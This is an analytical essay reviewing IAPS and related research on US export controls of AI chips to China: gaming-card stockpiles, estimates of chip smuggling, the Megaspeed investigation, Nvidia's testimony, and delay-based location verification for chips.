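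IAPS simulated the period to 2035 in three scenarios. In the baseline scenario, Chinese buyers import cards legally and try not to provoke stricter controls. IAPS thought this likely if the controls on Chinese chipmaking largely succeeded and policy on gaming cards stayed the same. In the "massive investment" scenario, buyers spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS thought this implausible because BIS would notice imports on that scale and react, so it treated the result as an upper limit. In the "improved enforcement" scenario, buyers have less access to legal imports and also rely on smuggling.

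A determined buyer could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number by about a factor of three. A high-end gaming card costs less than a tenth as much as a data center chip, and IAPS estimated that the data center chip would be about three times as fast at training large models in 2025. Three cards would therefore do the work of one data center chip for less than a third of the price, before counting the extra engineering. IAPS expected data center chips to be about five times as fast as gaming cards by 2035, which would reduce the savings.

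The stockpile would be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much compute as IAPS then expected GPT-5 to use, but not to keep up with the leading models. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* cites estimates that training a leading model could take millions of chips by 2030. The largest of these stockpiles would have as many chips, but worse ones than the estimates assume. IAPS also expected the cards to supply at most about a fifth as much compute as China's own AI chips.

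China would have little reason to use gaming cards if it could make enough AI chips of its own. The institute later estimated Chinese production at 1–2% of American production, which suggests that China can't make enough and that the cards are therefore more attractive. But smuggled and rented data center chips are also an option, and they are much easier to use.

The recommendations are mild. IAPS advised BIS to keep the distinction between gaming and data center chips for now, since nobody had found a technical definition that designers couldn't get around. It also advised BIS to deny the exception to companies on the Entity List and to any future card highly suitable for large AI workloads, and to require exporters to check their buyers. It suggested that manufacturers could void the warranty on cards they suspect have gone into data centers in countries of concern. A stricter policy would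 have affected millions of ordinary customers to close a fairly minor gap.

### Whether the controls backfire

A more serious objection than leaks is that the controls backfire by speeding up China's own chip industry and reducing American companies' sales and influence. John Villasenor, writing for the Brookings Institution after the release of R1, argued that Chinese companies had already learned to use compute very efficiently because it was scarce. He wrote that China will inevitably learn to make leading chips as well, and will then have both advantages.

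IAPS answers that if scarcity were an advantage, countries would tax imports of AI chips, companies would sell theirs off, and poorly equipped universities would produce most of the new algorithms. In fact, governments compete to import chips, and universities matter less and less. This refutes the idea that having less compute helps a country today, but it doesn't fully answer Villasenor, who was predicting what would happen once the scarcity ended. The brief on chipmaking equipment is the better reply, because it gives reasons to think the scarcity could last a long time.

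The argument that export controls backfire is stronger for equipment than for chips. Reinsch et al. (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, argue that the controls lead China to develop its own tools and buy more from suppliers in third countries, which eventually weakens American technological leadership. Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control Loopholes* notes that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA often face tight restrictions when their foreign competitors do not. IAPS wants allies to adopt tighter controls too. That would stop foreign firms from replacing the American ones, but the American firms would still lose their Chinese sales, and China would have even more reason to develop its own machines.

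The institute's premise that AI chips are scarce partly answers the concern about lost revenue. If buyers elsewhere want more chips than Nvidia can supply, Nvidia can sell them the chips that don't go to China. Scarcity doesn't resolve the concern about lost influence, because developers who learn to work with Huawei's chips may not come back. CSIS would reply that the controls are about who leads in AI rather than who sells semiconductors, so losing part of a chip market could be justified. In its comment on the Diffusion Framework, IAPS conceded that overly broad or complex rules can stifle legitimate trade and strain relations with allies.

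China can also retaliate. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes how it responded with licensing rules on rare earths and critical minerals, which American manufacturers and weapons makers need. The controls therefore cause harm beyond any losses at Nvidia, and the essay on compute doesn't account for it. The comparison with oil should have raised the issue, since an embargo can provoke the country it is meant to weaken.

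Other critics doubt that the controls can work at all. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) calls hardware controls futile. It describes Chinese companies stockpiling chips whenever they expect a new restriction and obtaining others through foreign firms. New rules have indeed been poorly timed. Plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, leaked nearly six months before the rules came out in December 2024, and IFP reports that Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. But this is evidence of slow rule-making, and IFP concludes that earlier action would have worked better. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the more modest claim that hardware controls alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI. IAPS could agree, since it aims to preserve a lead.

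The value of such a lead depends on when AI becomes powerful enough to change the balance between states. If that happens within a few years, a delay in China's chip production could cover the period that matters most. If it takes decades, China will probably have its own machines by then. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made a similar argument that efforts to control where chips are made would come too late if AI advanced quickly and matter little if it didn't. After Grunewald replied in the comments, the writer conceded that export controls, at least, would probably matter. They work faster than building factories because they withhold chips that already exist.

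### Racing with China and cooperating on safety

Some people worry that trying to stay ahead of China will make it harder for the two countries to agree on safety. If each government thinks the other would use a pause to catch up, neither will slow down to deal with a dangerous model. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames advocates of controlling compute for helping to start a race that it expects nobody to win. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urges both governments to use their September 2026 talks to define urgent safety concerns and share research. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) takes the view that a lead gives time for caution, but warns that any American slowdown would require matching restraint from China.

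IAPS supports both tighter controls and more contact between the United States and China. It has proposed that the two countries hold regular talks on AI risks and incidents, drawing on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which their armed forces discuss safety at sea. After the two governments agreed to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, IAPS suggested a standard written form for serious cases and described whom each side should notify. These precautions are sensible, but they do little about the AI race itself because neither government would have to give up an advantage to adopt them.

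In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne, of the institute's compute team, and Petrie (2025) make a more ambitious proposal. They suggest adding a separate processor to AI chips that could prove what a chip had been used for and enforce agreed limits on its future use. Two rival blocs might each supply one such processor, and the chip would lock if the processors' outputs disagreed. Inspectors would also test a random sample of new devices. If they tested one in a thousand, and someone had tampered with a thousand devices, they would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of catching at least one. With a hundred compromised devices, the chance falls to under 10%, and a single one may be enough to steal a powerful model, so Aarne and Petrie want several other layers of inspection.

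Such a system would use the concentration of the chip industry to support an agreement rather than a lead. It would also need China's trust, and here the two halves of the institute's strategy conflict. The more chips China learns to make for itself, the more factories an agreement has to cover, and Beijing has little reason to rely on security hardware from a country that has spent years cutting off its chip supply.

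## Chip smuggling and how its scale is estimated

Smuggling, the deliberate form of diversion, usually means buying a controlled chip in a third country and lying about where it will go. A Chinese company can also use American AI chips without smuggling. It can buy chips that the rules allow or for which BIS has granted a license, rent chips in another country over the internet, or use chips that it stockpiled before a new rule took effect.

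Politicians often group chip smuggling with renting remote access to chips. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, lists smuggling and "remote access workarounds" together as ways to evade or violate the controls. Researchers who count smuggled chips don't include rented ones.

Stockpiling is harder to rule out, because researchers who find a chip in China can't easily tell when it arrived. An Nvidia A100 could have been imported legally before October 2022. The H100 went on sale in March 2023, after the controls had begun, so an H100 in China is much better evidence of smuggling. Reselling such chips is legal within China, as Epoch AI points out, so sellers advertise them openly and researchers can count the listings.

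### The 2023 forecast

The institute published its first study of chip smuggling in October 2023, when known cases involved tens of chips at a time. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) asked how many chips people linked to the Chinese state could obtain if they tried to smuggle them on a large scale and the United States took no new measures to stop them. They estimated that between 25 and 5,000 controlled chips would reach China in 2023, probably in the hundreds.

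Grunewald and Aird modeled two smuggling schemes for 2025. In one, many shell companies place small orders with distributors in several countries, which they estimated would yield 1,500 chips, with a 95% interval from 10 to 190,000. In the other, a few real cloud companies serve as fronts, order in bulk from Nvidia or server makers, and send much of the hardware on to China. Large buyers face stricter vetting, but the estimate for this scheme was still higher, at 14,000 chips (900 to 210,000). Grunewald and Aird then allowed for flaws in their method and for a general sense that smuggling is harder than it looks from the outside. Their overall estimate was 5,500 chips, with an interval from 150 to 200,000 and about a 20% chance of more than 25,000.

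If later estimates are roughly right, this forecast was much too low. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips, which is above the top of the forecast's interval. The allowance for practical difficulty seems to have moved the forecast in the wrong direction. Grunewald and Aird were right, though, that smuggling would become more attractive because the rules set fixed performance limits while the chips sold elsewhere kept improving.

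They were probably also right that the cost of smuggling would not deter buyers. They estimated that buyers would get 20% less computing per dollar under the first scheme and 3% less under the second if the smuggler only broke even. Actual sellers wanted a profit, and Chinese buyers still paid their prices. In one deal on Epoch AI's list, a broker sold servers worth about $180 million for $230 million, and in another the price was roughly double the manufacturer's.

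### The evidence in 2025

By 2025 journalists had found a much larger trade. Grunewald and Fist (2025) compiled the evidence and tried to estimate the total for 2024 in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published the paper in collaboration with IAPS. Fist works on technology policy at CNAS and the Institute for Progress.

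Some of the evidence for smuggling concerns motive and precedent. Chinese traders had ignored American export law before, notably by sending US chips to Russia, a trade that grew from $51 million in 2021 to over $570 million in 2022. Chinese developers also strongly preferred American hardware. Epoch AI knew the hardware used for 22 notable models developed only in China, and two of them had used Chinese chips. The best banned chip was about seven times as good for training as the best one Nvidia could legally sell to China. This evidence makes smuggling likely but doesn't show its scale.

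Press reports give figures for individual deals. One broker reportedly handled an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, and another arranged a sale worth $103 million. Singapore charged three people over servers worth $390 million. Sellers interviewed by reporters described a fairly simple trade that used shell companies abroad and false labels on the boxes. Delivery took weeks.

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Applying those averages to every listing gives 98,400 chips (57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400), evidently the source of their figure of around 100,000. But only some sellers on one of the three sites gave stock figures, and several sellers may have been advertising the same chips. Grunewald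 and Fist call the data patchy and likely unreliable, and treat the listings mainly as proof that a market exists.

They also suspect that a reasonable share of the chips Nvidia sold to Singapore went to China, because those sales made up 18% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 and Southeast Asia has few AI companies. This is weaker evidence, since a company can place an order in Singapore for a data center somewhere else.

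### Working through the estimate

Grunewald and Fist used a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate total smuggling from scattered reports. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from a range the researchers consider plausible, calculates a total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is.

The simulation has the same two schemes as the 2023 study. For the shell companies, it multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Wall Street Journal reporters had found about 70 sellers and spoken to 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed the true number could be half or double that, and used a range of 38 to 150. They put average sales at 17 to 1,000 chips per seller per month. For the cloud companies, they assumed one to ten fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99% of them.

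The geometric midpoints of the first two ranges are about 75 sellers and 130 chips per seller a month, which gives roughly 118,000 chips a year. The same method gives about 63,000 for the cloud fronts. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their midpoints.

| Input | Range | Chips per year at the low end | Chips per year at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers in China | 38 to 150 | 59,000 | 235,000 |
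| Chips per seller per month | 17 to 1,000 | 15,000 | 906,000 |
| Cloud companies used as fronts | 1 to 10 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Chips ordered per front | 10,000 to 100,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Share diverted to China | 40% to 99% | 40,000 | 100,000 |

Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that only the shell companies mattered in 2024, a 20% chance that both schemes did, and a 5% chance that their whole framework was wrong. The 20% chance that the cloud fronts also mattered raises the median from 118,000 chips to the published figure of around 140,000. Their full range is 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI, which had their code, reports a 90% interval of 17,000 to 772,000.

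Sales per seller add the most uncertainty to the estimate. Their range spans a factor of almost 60, compared with a factor of four for the number of sellers, and the simulation multiplies the two inputs, so their uncertainties compound. Grunewald and Fist found that the news reports averaged about 200 chips per seller per year, or about 17 a month, the bottom of their range. With 75 sellers, that average would give a total of only 15,000 chips a year.

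The reason for the higher estimate was that reporters had found single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, and the larger, more professional smugglers may have escaped notice. But journalists are more likely to hear about big deals than small ones, as the paper acknowledges, and a chip that passes from one seller to another could be counted twice. So the median estimate of 140,000 chips depends heavily on a judgment about sellers nobody has observed.

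Grunewald and Fist describe their result as an extrapolation from known reports, and acknowledge that they concentrated on how smuggling could succeed rather than how it could fail. They are less careful in one passage, which says the evidence "strongly suggests" that at least 100,000 chips were smuggled. Elsewhere they call this more likely than not, which fits their model better. If the inputs follow the usual skewed distributions, the chance that the total passed 100,000 is only about 60%.

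This uncertainty also affects estimates of how much smuggling helps China, which is what officials care about. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smuggled chips supplied between 1% and 40% of the training compute that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. Smuggling would hardly matter at the low end of that range but would seriously weaken the controls at the high end.

### Later estimates

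Other researchers have since put the total higher. The intervals in this table are 95% for Grunewald and Aird and 90% for the rest.

| Estimate | Year covered | Central figure | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird, if smugglers aimed for large scale | 2025 | 5,500 | 150 to 200,000 |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | about 140,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000 to 388,000 |
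| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |

The estimates in the last four rows are not all independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure and projected it forward. Epoch AI took its range for the number of sellers in 2024, and most of its range for their sales, from Grunewald and Fist.

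Epoch AI also took the new step of counting chips leaving the legal supply chain as well as chips on sale in China. The cases that prosecutors and journalists had described by the end of 2025 totaled nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases gave a median of about 530,000, compared with about 700,000 for the sales-based estimate. Epoch AI combined the two into an estimate of 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

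This method replaces one uncertain estimate, sales per seller, with another, the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI used a range of 10 to 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The same list of cases implies eight times as much smuggling at 10% as at 80%, and Epoch AI says the evidence can't settle which figure is closer to the truth. Two cases, the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, make up about 89% of the computing power on the list.

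Estimates of smuggling based on trade records vary widely depending on who interprets the records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could explain the gap of over $3 billion, but so could other discrepancies in how the two countries record trade, and not every server contains restricted chips.

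C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual shipments instead. It identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. That would buy fewer than 300 H100s at the $50,000 per chip that one Chinese buyer reportedly paid. C4ADS also found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips. These figures are closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the total, because C4ADS counted only what it could find in records, and competent smugglers misdeclare their shipments.

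### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed investigation

Court cases provide better evidence that smuggling happens. By November 2026, federal prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations over semiconductors allegedly worth billions of dollars, according to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026). BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes the largest case, in which the Justice Department accused a co-founder of Supermicro and two others of diverting servers to China with false documents and dummy equipment to fool auditors. A second case from the same month involved orders for 750 servers worth about $170 million. Later in the year, federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company over servers worth more than $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

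The sums in an indictment don't show how many chips reached China. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to an intermediary and that most of them continued to China. But the indictment specifies only $510 million worth that arrived, in April and May of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Only one case on Epoch AI's list has a chip count supported by a plea deal, and it involves 1,776 H100s.

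Megaspeed is the most disputed case. Alice Huang founded the company in Singapore in 2023, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but that Nvidia had found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or some may have been in storage. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled.

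The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to the joint statement. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records. The following month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The November 2026 statement announced no charges against Megaspeed.

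If the allegations are true, large buyers were more important than Grunewald and Fist assumed in their 2025 paper. They gave only a 20% chance that cloud companies acting as fronts played a major part in 2024, and most of their estimate comes from small sellers. Megaspeed would fit the pattern of a front company quite well. The missing chips are 37% of its imports, just below the lowest share they expected a front to divert.

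Reporters found firmer evidence in China that November. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) recounts Bloomberg's investigation, which found that two Chinese companies had listed restricted servers in loan documents for a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. One company had pledged a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips as security for a loan of about $14 million. The other had listed a GB200 server and 32 servers with H200 chips. The GB300 and GB200 are Blackwell chips, which sellers have never been allowed to ship to China without a US license.

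The reporters used the rack's serial number to trace it to Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built it. Gigabyte would not name the rack's first customer. On November 30 it announced that it was investigating whether it had shipped the rack to a client in Malaysia in 2025, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026). Nobody has established how the rack got to Shanghai. The company that pledged the rack describes its ties to Megaspeed as ordinary commercial cooperation.

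A serial number in a bank's files is stronger evidence of smuggling than a gap in an inventory, and an unlicensed Blackwell rack in Shanghai is hard to explain innocently. But the rack has 72 chips, and 32 typical H200 servers would hold 256. Finding these few hundred chips is almost no help in estimating whether the total is 100,000 or a million. Prosecutions don't settle the total either, because the authorities choose cases they can prove, and nobody knows how many others they have missed.

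### What Nvidia has said

Nvidia long maintained publicly that chip smuggling was not a real problem. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and dismissed some reports as "tall tales", according to CyberScoop. The company also said that it required its customers and partners to follow the export rules, and that illicit trade would burden its business.

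Huang had changed his position by December 2026. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) describes his 11-hour interview with two House committees on December 1. In a prepared statement, Huang said that Nvidia had complied with the law, that it had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, and that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted Nvidia's chips. According to Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat on one of the committees, Huang conceded by the end of the interview that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China.

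Two days later, Huang publicly told the Senate Banking Committee that computers with Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes his explanation that this happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". Huang still maintained that Nvidia had not knowingly diverted anything. He said the company had found no proof against Megaspeed but was investigating.

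Part of this defense is reasonable. Nvidia mostly sells to companies that build servers, and those servers may pass through several resellers before reaching their final user. Grunewald and Fist also write that the chip companies know little about their distribution networks. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed even though the government never put Megaspeed on the Entity List or sent Nvidia the formal letter that BIS uses to require a license for a particular customer.

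Huang testified that data centers often left Nvidia's computers in boxes for weeks or months, and that Nvidia got the impression Megaspeed did not want it to look in all the boxes. Nvidia's general counsel then blocked further sales to Megaspeed. But in the House interview, according to the committee's Republican majority, Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Megaspeed had bought, what checks Nvidia had done on it, or why the sales had stopped. Grunewald and Fist had argued a year and a half earlier that the law encourages this sort of ignorance.

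Huang's testimony matters mainly because Nvidia and its critics now agree that smuggling occurs. They still disagree about who knew and how much of it there is. The testimony adds little to the estimates, because he gave no total and the missing information lies further down the supply chain than Nvidia.

### Counting chips instead of estimating them

Both IAPS studies recommend that the government keep better records. In 2023, Grunewald and Aird were most confident in two measures, a registry of who owns controlled chips outside the United States and roughly $50 million more for BIS. They thought four others deserved further study: stricter checks by exporters, licenses for exports to key third countries, an interagency program to secure the supply chain, and help for Southeast Asian governments to verify buyers.

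Grunewald and Fist drafted regulations for the registry. Anyone who moved or sold more than 100 controlled AI computers or similar items within three months, in a deal involving a foreign place or owner, would have to report it to BIS by the end of the following month. The report would include serial numbers and the new owner's name and address. BIS could then have looked up the last declared owner of the Shanghai rack, if its seller had moved enough equipment to have to report. The threshold of 100 would let smugglers avoid reporting by splitting their orders, even though Grunewald and Fist warn that buyers can combine small orders into large clusters.

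Grunewald and Fist also wanted American intelligence agencies to map the smuggling networks, and they wanted Congress to grant the White House's request to raise the BIS budget from $191 million to $313 million. BIS had about $55 million for export enforcement in 2024, while smugglers made an estimated $140 million from three reported deals. Grunewald and Fist calculated that fines for 2,100 smuggled H100s a year would cover the increase. This assumes BIS can collect the fines, which is much easier with an American server maker than with a shell company abroad that has already closed.

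Other proposals in the paper include rewards for informants and a way to verify a chip's location from the chip itself. Location verification would address the main weakness of a registry, which is that it contains only what owners report, so a smuggler willing to mislabel a shipment could also give BIS a false address.

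## Checking where a chip is by timing its signals

BIS could check an owner's report of a chip's location if the chip gave reliable evidence of where it was. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), by its researchers Asher Brass Gershovich and Onni Aarne, describes a way to get this evidence. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip replies, and the time this takes limits how far away the chip can be. Brass Gershovich and Aarne concluded that chip companies could probably add this check soon and fairly cheaply, using only software.

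### Finding a chip or ruling out a country

Locating a chip is much harder than showing that it is not in a particular country. If officials could locate any chip with no prior information, they could look for stolen ones, confirm that a chip is in the data center its owner named, or notice a large cluster that might be training a model. But spotting a cluster requires locating chips to within a few kilometers, and an owner can distort the estimate by deliberately delaying a chip's messages. IAPS cites an experiment in which researchers moved a computer's apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

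To catch smuggling, BIS mostly needs evidence that a chip is not in China or another restricted country. Showing that a chip in Tokyo is close enough to a server in Osaka would provide this evidence without identifying the building the chip is in. Brass Gershovich and Aarne thought this narrower check was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, while finding a chip's exact location needed more research.

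GPS is usually accurate to within 3 to 100 meters, but a receiver works out its own position from satellite signals and then reports it, so officials have to trust both the signals and the report. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted and easy to fake. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without the ship's instruments showing anything wrong. Real signals also have trouble getting through the walls of a data center. Locating a chip from nearby cell towers or wifi networks has similar weaknesses and would probably require an antenna on the chip.

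Delay-based location verification is far less precise, with a typical accuracy of 10 to 1,000 km. Its advantage is that a server outside the owner's control makes the measurement.

### How the check works

The system relies on landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. A landmark server sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number it has never used before. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm the reply came from that chip, and measures how long the exchange took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

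The greatest possible distance between the server and the chip is then

d ≤ v × t / 2

where d is the distance, v is the speed of the signal and t is the round-trip time. The division by two is there because the signal has to go out and come back. Light in optical fiber travels at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 1 millisecond puts the chip at most 100 km away. Brass Gershovich and Aarne use the one-way time in their formula, which removes the division but gives the same answer.

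They illustrate the method with a landmark server in Osaka. A signal takes 4.665 milliseconds to reach it from a data center in Tokyo, so a chip there can be at most 933 km from Osaka. A circle of that size reaches North Korea but not China, and they thought a chip in North Korea could hardly reply so fast over the country's poor internet connections. If the Japanese buyer resells the chip to a company in Shanghai, the one-way time rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the limit to 4,848 km, which covers most of China. An official could no longer rule out China and would have a reason to investigate. This would not prove smuggling, because a chip in Japan with a very slow connection could give the same result.

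The limit is loose because signals seldom take the shortest route and equipment along the way often delays them. Shanghai is only about 1,400 km from Osaka, less than a third of the calculated limit. A message from Moscow to New York may go through Stockholm and Munich and cover 11,050 km instead of 7,500. In the worst case the measurement is useless. IAPS reports an average round trip of 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. For 356 milliseconds, the formula gives a limit of 35,600 km, which is more than the distance between any two places on Earth.

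Delay can't make a chip seem closer than it is. Suppose a chip is 500 km from the server. Its signals need at least 5 milliseconds to travel there and back through fiber. Congestion, a detour or a deliberate pause might raise the time to 8 milliseconds, which would raise the chip's maximum possible distance to 800 km, but nothing can bring the time below 5 milliseconds while the signal is in fiber. A smuggler who slows down a chip's replies therefore only makes it harder to show that the chip is outside China. This is why ruling out a country is easier than locating a chip, since extra delay can shift the estimated location.

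The guarantee holds only if the formula uses the fastest speed at which a signal could travel. Radio and laser links can carry signals at close to 300,000 km per second, the speed of light in a vacuum, which is about 50% faster than light in fiber. If officials use that speed, the distance limit holds however the signal is sent, but every limit becomes about 50% larger.

| Exchange | Round-trip time | Limit at fiber speed | Limit at vacuum speed |
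|---|---|---|---|
| Simple example | 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| Osaka and Tokyo | 9.33 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Osaka and Shanghai | 48.48 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |
| Seoul and Shanghai | 356 ms | 35,600 km | 53,400 km |

At the higher speed, the circle around Osaka for the Tokyo chip would include parts of China, so an honest owner would fail the check. After some tests with real network times, Brass Gershovich and Aarne expected such failures to be common, perhaps in more than half of cases. More landmark servers would help, since one in Tokyo would get a much faster reply.

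A later design with the same title as the IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, adds several practical steps. Each server measures the delay repeatedly, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest result, because extra delays can only lengthen the measured time. The servers also exchange messages to learn how delay relates to distance in their region, then draw a curve that covers about 95% of those measurements. Officials look for a consistent pattern over hours or days before treating a chip as suspicious.

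The curve gives tighter limits, but physics doesn't guarantee them. About one pair of servers in 20 is farther apart than the curve's limit. An owner with an unusually fast private line could also make a chip look closer than it is, a danger that IAPS takes seriously. The fixed limit at fiber speed doesn't have this problem, since light goes no faster in a private fiber than in a public one. It would be sensible to clear chips with the fixed limit and use the curve to decide which of the remaining chips to investigate first.

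### Servers and costs

A landmark server can clear a chip only if the server is farther from every restricted country than the maximum distance it calculates for the chip. IAPS expected a few servers to be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. In East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe, a server might cover only one large city or a small region. For example, Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a server there would need a reply within 1 millisecond to rule out Russia.

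Brass Gershovich and Aarne thought that the system would need at most several dozen servers and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer later reported in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that IAPS estimates the system would need 100 to 500 new servers, at about $25,000 a year each.

| Estimate | Servers | Cost per server | Total for three years |
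|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS in 2024 | several dozen (50 assumed here) | $1,500–3,000 to install, then $2,000–6,500 a year | about $0.4–1.1 million |
| Later IAPS figure reported by Transformer | 100–500 | about $25,000 a year | $7.5–37.5 million |

The two estimates differ in both the number of servers and the price of each. The numbers probably differ partly because a few dozen servers may be enough to show that most chips are outside China, but estimating where they are takes more. Studies cited in the later design used 80 servers to get within about 100 km in Europe and 450 to do about as well in the United States. The difference in price is harder to explain, because Transformer doesn't break down the $25,000. Brass Gershovich and Aarne called their prices extremely tentative and counted only the purchase, installation, data center fees and maintenance of ordinary servers. Neither estimate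 seems to include the chip company's engineering or the investigators who would follow up on failed checks.

The claim of under $1 million therefore looks too low for a system that the government would rely on. The higher estimate is $2.5–12.5 million a year, and even the top of that range is less than a quarter of BIS's 2024 export enforcement budget. The cost could fall if the operator rented existing servers. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 used Google's cloud servers, according to Transformer.

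### Other mechanisms built into chips

A location check is one kind of hardware-enabled mechanism, a secure component in a chip or related hardware that helps enforce a rule or show that someone is following it. Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers examined these mechanisms in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report for CNAS. In December 2024, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* summarized that work for officials. Such mechanisms are already common in other products. The iPhone has one that blocks unauthorized apps, and Google uses another to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers.

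A location check gives officials information without affecting how the chip runs, but some of the other mechanisms would restrict what a chip can do. One would limit how many chips can exchange data at high speed, so that a buyer could use them for ordinary computing but not join thousands of them to train a leading model. Another would make a chip depend on a license that runs down as the chip does calculations. When the license ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until the owner got a new license.

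The argument for security features on chips, such as location checks, is that export controls are too broad without them. BIS doesn't know who holds a chip after export or what they use it for, so it has to restrict whole countries and classes of product, including many harmless buyers. CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department promise to exempt chips with agreed security features from new restrictions. BIS had already asked in October 2023 for ideas about hardware that could limit the training of large models, and said it might exempt such products from some controls. IAPS similarly argues that location checks could reduce the need for country-wide bans.

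This is probably the best reason for a chip company to cooperate, since it could then sell more chips. But the company would have to trust the promise to last longer than it takes to design a new chip, and the government abandoned the AI Diffusion Framework after four months. Location checks require less of this trust than the other mechanisms because they may not need a new design. CNAS recommended introducing them first and doing more research on the rest.

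### Keys, silent chips and chips in transit

The timing shows how far away the machine that signs the reply is. If someone copied a chip's secret key to a computer in a permitted country, that computer could answer for the chip, and the formula would give the computer's distance instead. The method therefore depends on keeping the key inside the chip. James Petrie, a specialist in computing security at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025) that Nvidia puts its key directly on the processor, where it is very small and hard to remove.

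That would deter most resellers, but perhaps not a government with a good laboratory. CNAS warns that companies don't usually design these protections to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware, and a smuggler's customer can keep a chip for years. Someone who physically extracted a key from one chip would have to repeat the work for the next, which would be slow for a cluster of thousands, but a flaw in Nvidia's software could expose many chips at once.

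Most AI chips also can't run the exchange by themselves. An ordinary processor in the same server has to pass the messages on, and engineers must make sure it can't sign them itself. IAPS leaves the details of the cryptography to later research, a large gap in a paper about security. It still argues for going ahead because an imperfect check catches careless smugglers, much as a spam filter is useful without stopping every message. Companies that fear punishment would seldom try to cheat, and those willing to cheat in secret would have to get every answer right. A hostile state might not care about being caught, but it would still have to spend money on evasion.

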